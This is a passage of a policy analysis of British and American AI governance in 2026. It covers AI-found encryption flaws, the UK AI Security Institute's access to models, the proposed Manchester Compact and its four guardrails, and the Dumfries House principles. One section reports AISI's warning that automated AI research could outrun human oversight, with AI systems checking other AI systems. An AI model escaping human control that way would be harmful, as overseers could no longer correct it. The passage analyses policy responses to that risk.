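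The NSA had already said on 2 December that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. The NSA, the White House cyber office (ONCD) and the US cybersecurity agency added that there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. They urged a faster move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers and does not share the weaknesses. Some American companies knew more than the public. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something."

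Britain responded publicly a day later. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said the discovery was new and "valid" and concerned algorithms now in use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. He would not give details. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the American government had briefed Britain.

Whitehouse's word "valid" suggests that British experts had seen enough to judge the mathematics, but he did not say whether they had checked it themselves. It is not known how long Britain waited for the briefing. No public information suggests that AISI was involved.

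Companies had good reason to tell their own government first. Anthropic had promised the US government in June that it would report security risks, and had made no such promise to the UK government. The NSA helps protect American secrets that depend on this encryption, and it warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Naming the weak algorithms would show those adversaries where to look. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws* reports that the two companies are keeping their methods and the dates of their discoveries secret for similar reasons.

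This is the strongest example in favour of a single, secret channel, and Britain does not seem to have suffered from it. Whitehouse said that 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. He thought the NCSC's timetable, which gives the most important services until 2031 and everyone else until 2035, was still sufficient. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027. The gap between those dates is a little uncomfortable because the companies know what they found and most British organisations do not, though technology firms can also move faster than large public bodies such as a health service.

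The arrangement's weakness is that Britain depended on Washington's decision to pass the news on. Washington did so here, when both governments wanted the same thing from their companies. Anyone who wasn't briefed also has to take the cryptography assessment on trust. Zero Energy, by contrast, came with a technical report and a list of its faults, so a critic could point out that the setup error had helped the models.

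The channel also poses a risk to the companies. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies did not confirm this, but wrote that slowing legitimate research "will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries". If the NSA did ask, the request shows how a government that learns of a finding first may try to control what happens next.

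### What the restrictions have cost so far

AISI is known to have missed only one pre-release test, that of Mythos 5.1. It may also have missed the tests of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which went on sale before the White House dropped its request.

Nobody knows which faults AISI would have found in those models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say it found dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests over three years, so a missed test has probably left some flaw for Anthropic or an attacker to discover later. No one has linked an attack to a missed test.

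The gaps in publication are larger than the gaps in testing. The largest known one is CAISI's unpublished findings on American models since June, and the British government does not publish everything that AISI finds either. The joint pre-release reports ended long before the dispute of September 2026. The public may have lost more when they ended than it did from the dispute, because two institutes with different tests no longer report on the same American model in one place.

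The network has lost no members, and AISI and CAISI produced the Kimi K3 assessment seven months after the US suspended the memorandum covering their joint work. This suggests that technical staff can keep cooperating during a political dispute as long as the model being tested is not American.

The larger fear is that companies could send AISI fewer models, or send them later, without announcing it, if they conclude that giving it models annoys the White House. OpenAI does not seem to have concluded this, since AISI ran the Zero Energy test on OpenAI's newest model with the safeguards off. The published results cover only OpenAI's models, but AISI says it will test other companies' models next. Whether those include Anthropic's newest Mythos will be a better sign of AISI's access than ministers' statements have been.

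## The proposed Manchester Compact on AI safety

On 22 September 2026 Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, told the United Nations that Britain wanted to be an "honest broker" in a divided world, starting with frontier AI. He promised to put AI at the heart of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. By the end of November his aim had become known as the Manchester Compact, after the city where the G20 leaders will meet. His offer to act as a broker relies on AISI, which gives Britain a closer view of new American models than almost any other foreign government has.

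### The offer and the American answer

Burnham argued that elected governments should take the fundamental decisions about AI, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). His model was the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when the G20 set up small working groups to settle principles that each country then applied at home. He wanted global principles and standards that would give governments "transparency and access". He also praised AISI for working alongside the United States. Two days later the public learned that the White House had asked American companies to keep new models from AISI, a request it dropped in October.

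The comparison with 2008 makes the plan look more workable than it is. In 2008, most governments wanted to rescue the banks and already had regulators who could apply whatever the G20 agreed. Few countries today have a regulator for frontier models, and the American government opposes the idea.

President Trump said in his own speech to the United Nations that the United States would totally reject any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026). WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes his social media post from the same month, which said the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

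Trump maintains that existing rules are enough and that the United States must keep its lead over China, according to RMF24's *Na taką samodzielność AI pozwolić nie możemy. Eksperci ostrzegają*. Outsiders could check an American laboratory far more easily than a Chinese one, because its staff talk more freely and the courts are independent, so a worldwide rule might slow only the country that obeyed it.

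This is a good objection to a global slowdown, but Burnham has not proposed one. He asks for control, disclosure and testing, and Trump's officials already ask companies to submit their most capable models for review. RMF24 reports that the White House has also announced a channel with China for dealing with AI incidents. So the administration accepts some international coordination, as long as it controls the terms.

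### Four guardrails

On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, which is made up of senior MPs, that AI was at a "tipping point". He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little or no human involvement. 10 Downing Street listed four guardrails on which he wants urgent international agreement:

- **Human control:** AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
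- **Openness about risks:** developers tell governments and the public what they know and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent checks:** outside experts can verify that developers are managing the risks.
- **Public benefit:** AI serves science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

A company can do the second and third next week. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee the first for much more capable systems, and the fourth leaves every government free to decide what counts as a benefit. The announcement contains no draft text and does not settle whether the compact would be legally binding.

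Burnham also told MPs that AI tools had enabled a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and that more AI-assisted attacks were reported in November than in the previous six months combined. Investigators have not established who attacked the department. The figures support spending on cyber defence more directly than a compact, since a criminal using a downloaded model would not be a party to it.

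### AISI's letter of 29 November

Burnham based his warning on a letter from AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, which the institute published at his request on 30 November. The letter contains figures the companies had shared about AI doing their research. Inc. Russia, a business news site, describes the letter in detail.

In August, Claude did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic includes a task in this figure when Claude can complete most of it "end-to-end from a high-level prompt", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing AI agents that did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, about 12 times as much as at the start of the year. At the prices OpenAI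 charges customers, the agents' work in September would have cost roughly twice what the company paid its researchers, excluding shares.

De Zoete and Burnikell thought even partial automation was dangerous. If AI writes more code and runs more experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and a mistake those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. Companies also use their best models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. The directors wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much stronger systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They feared clear signs of self-improvement might appear only after it had begun, UA.News'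 *British PM to create AI committee* reports.

They concluded that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee them, but remained "highly uncertain". A shortage of computing power or training data could slow progress, as could AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. They acknowledged that many of the figures were the companies' own estimates.

The figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster the models improve. Six days of agents' work may include a lot that the researcher throws away, and the list price overstates what it costs OpenAI to run its own model. In an October 2026 RAND paper, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found it unclear how much AI was speeding up research, because no laboratory reports this systematically. They knew of no system that sets its own research agenda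 or designs its successor.

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, later estimated that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), by Dean Ball, notes sceptics' replies that Anthropic had redacted much of the data and that its spending on computing power was growing even faster. Whichever side is right, the disagreement is a reason to want the second guardrail, because governments can't settle it while the companies choose what to disclose.

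### From Miami to Manchester

Burnham intends to present his ideas at the G20 meeting in Florida later in December, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the meeting. Inc. Russia describes these as draft voluntary standards for the industry that cover the monitoring of frontier models, openness about automated research, and risk management.

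Britain's presidency begins in January, and the leaders meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. Burnham accepts that the world can't wait that long to act. At the growth rate AISI estimated in February, the length of hacking tasks AI can handle would increase almost sixfold between Burnham's statement to MPs and the summit, so a standard written for this winter's models may need rewriting before leaders sign it.

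The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). Its leaders work by consensus, so the United States, China or Russia could each keep a commitment out of the final text. The leaders' declarations are not legally binding.

In 2023, Britain got 28 countries, including the US and China, to agree at Bletchley Park that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", according to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). The agreement imposed few obligations, and Joe Biden was US president at the time. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wants a treaty on superintelligence instead, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. A treaty would bind the countries that ratified it, but persuading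 countries to ratify it takes longer. According to Westminster Brief, a member of the Lords was still asking in June when Britain would ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention, which it had signed nearly two years earlier.

### The palace meeting

King Charles III had invited AI executives to Dumfries House, his Scottish estate, in September. On 4 December he received many of the same companies at Buckingham Palace, where the Ditchley Foundation, a charity that works on transatlantic relations, published ten "Dumfries House Principles". Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon sent representatives, and Burnham attended.

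The principles call for AI that is safe, honest and transparent by design, with its benefits and burdens shared fairly. Some are more specific than Burnham's guardrails. These require humans to make the decisions to kill, convict, or deny someone care or liberty, and call for international agreement on red lines for biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems. Developers and the organisations that use their models would share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", which could cost them a great deal if a country put it into law.

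The companies helped draft the principles, but none has formally signed them yet, and there is no enforcement or duty to report, according to Freedom Bunker's *'Little Time To Lose'* (2026). IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reports that Ditchley describes the aim as framing human values and limits rather than prescribing a regulatory system. The meeting gave Burnham wording he could borrow and showed that the companies will attend if a king invites them.

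### Where the companies stand

Anthropic has asked for the most. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in September that companies and countries might coordinate a slowdown. The legislation he proposed in November would include measures to manage the pace of frontier development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). A coordinated slowdown would also suit a company whose model is ahead, because its rivals would have less chance to catch up. On the day Burnham spoke to MPs, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. The delay is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, though Anthropic itself chose how long it would last.

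Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wants international standards and far more money and talent for safety research. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that he also praised the palace principles for looking "beyond regulation". OpenAI sent George Osborne to the palace, where he said safety should set the pace of progress. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supports a British role.

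Nvidia, which sells chips to all of them, takes a different view. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at Dumfries House that each company should make its own products safe and hold them back if they aren't, according to The Korea Times' *The king and AI* (2026). Days later he said in an interview that if laboratories couldn't make their models safe, "we have to shut the labs down". He did not explain who would decide that they had failed, which the third guardrail is meant to settle.

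None of these statements commits a company to the compact. InfoCom reports that senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta signed a paper in September asking leaders to negotiate international agreements, but they signed as individuals, and three of the companies declined to comment on it.

Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing for himself, is more sceptical. He supports laws worldwide to keep humans in control of AI development. But he objects to treating all use of AI to improve AI as dangerous, because researchers have used AI this way for years, and he fears that broad limits would block progress in medicine. He could accept the first guardrail if it were read narrowly.

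### What a compact could do without Washington

The National reports that the British government has also talked of a regulatory coalition of the willing. Countries that joined could make disclosure a condition of selling AI to their citizens. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, suggests such a condition for Britain alone in IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Britain, the European Union, Canada and Japan together would be a market that no American developer would want to lose, so they could require incident reports, published risk assessments and an independent audit without US approval.

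Washington could still retaliate. It threatened a 100% tariff over a 2% tax, and rules of this kind would also fall mostly on American firms. A Chinese company that posts its model online for anyone to download may have no office or customers in the coalition, which would make it hard to penalise.

Pre-release testing would be harder to secure this way. The US government has shown that it can treat foreigners' use of a model as an export, and that companies comply when it merely asks them to wait. The government would have more trouble arguing that a short report on a safety failure is an export. A coalition could therefore secure most of the second guardrail, and the part of the third that relies on documents.

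American consent matters most for the first guardrail. The main risk the letter raises is AI research inside the laboratories, on models that foreigners cannot buy. A coalition could require companies to share information about that research as a condition of selling their other products, but it could not send inspectors into a San Francisco laboratory or order a company to stop a training run there.

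Britain would bargain from a stronger position if it had its own binding AI law. Ritchie (2026) argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the binding rules Labour promised in 2024 are now good policy and good politics. Ministers have not yet published a bill, so Burnham is asking other countries to agree to duties that Britain does not impose.

### Whether Britain can be the broker

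Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI argued before the palace meeting that Britain benefits from being neither the United States nor China. He accepted that those two countries lead the world in AI but said Britain was still "a voice", according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). The attendance at Dumfries House gives his argument some support, since the chair of China's expert committee on AI governance sat with American executives there, according to the Greek site reporter.gr, which draws on The Wall Street Journal.

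Britain also has expertise to offer. It brought together more than 100 experts to write the International AI Safety Report, with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 governments (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). AISI's annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to WSOC-TV. Burnham has offered the institute's help to other countries, and this work could build on the existing network of institutes.

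But much of AISI's value as an adviser depends on access to American companies' models. According to reporter.gr, the weakness of the British strategy became obvious when Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute. Ministers then avoided criticising Washington in public, presumably because they wanted the access back. If Britain feels unable to criticise the US, it will have trouble persuading China that it is a neutral broker, and China is already suspicious of American companies' calls for a joint slowdown.

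Some of Britain's supporters don't want neutrality. Alan Woodward, a professor at the University of Surrey, told the Journal that the aim was to ensure Britain and others did not leave AI governance to the United States alone. In Washington, that sounds like a foreign attempt to regulate American companies.

AISI's dependence on American models matters less while countries are only drafting standards, because it can write a good standard for reporting incidents without the latest Claude. It would matter much more once a compact was in force and somebody had to check whether companies were complying. If AISI did the checking, the US government could interrupt inspections with a phone call. The United States and China can also discuss incidents through their new channel, without a broker.
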